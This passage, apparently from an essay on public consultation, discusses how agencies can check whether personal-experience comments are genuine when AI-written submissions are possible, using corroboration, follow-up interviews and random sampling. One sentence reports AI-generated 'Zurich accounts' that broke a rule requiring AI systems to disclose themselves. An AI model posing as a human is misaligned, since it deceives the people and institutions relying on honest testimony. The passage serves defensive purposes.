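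An agency can corroborate an account without asking who the speaker is, by comparing it with maintenance logs, pay agreements or reports from people who don't know each other. This works well for the broken lift and badly for a private conversation with a doctor. It also goes wrong if checkers look for resemblance instead of independent evidence. Ratele and colleagues list six moments that more than one of the Gugulethu mothers described. Konile, who had no television, left out three of them: her last contact with her son, seeing his body on television, and the inquest with the police harassment around it. A checker who expected matching stories might have doubted her, the poorest of the four women, because her account differed. A language model learns from what people commonly write, so it would probably have included the television in her account.

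Follow-up questions are quick to ask, and they clear up misunderstandings better than they expose lies. Asking "Who said that, you or the doctor?" would have fixed the worst error in Konile's transcript in a few seconds. A model can answer written questions as fluently as it wrote the first comment, so an agency that suspects fabrication needs to ask in person or by video. That takes staff time and may require a sign-language interpreter. It can also distress people who have already described the worst event of their lives. The Irish women could bring a partner or friend and could withdraw at any time.

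Even accurate detectors of AI-written text wouldn't solve the problem. A Deaf signer whose second language is English might ask a model to polish her comment, and the experience in it would still be hers. Someone else can invent an experience without using AI. Jaidka and Ahmed also doubt that rules requiring AI systems to identify themselves are enough, since the Zurich accounts broke such a rule.

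An agency can check a random sample instead of everyone. Suppose it interviews 30 randomly chosen apparent signers and finds that all of them are genuine. If more than 10% of the apparent signers were impostors, the chance of this result would be below 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. This check is useful before reporting that most signers object to a term, because a few impostors distort a small group's figure much more than the overall total. The calculation works only if all 30 agree to an interview. Some honest people will refuse, and the agency shouldn't count a refusal as proof of fraud.

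What the agency checks can also depend on how it will use the comment. To count positions, it needs to know only that each comment comes from a different real person, and it can learn that without asking about deafness or abortion. If a comment leads it to a fault that engineers can inspect, the commenter's history hardly matters. The hard cases are decisions that would rest on one unconfirmed account of something that left no record. In these cases, the agency can offer the commenter a confidential conversation and look for other people with the same experience. If neither confirms the account, the agency can publish it as unconfirmed.
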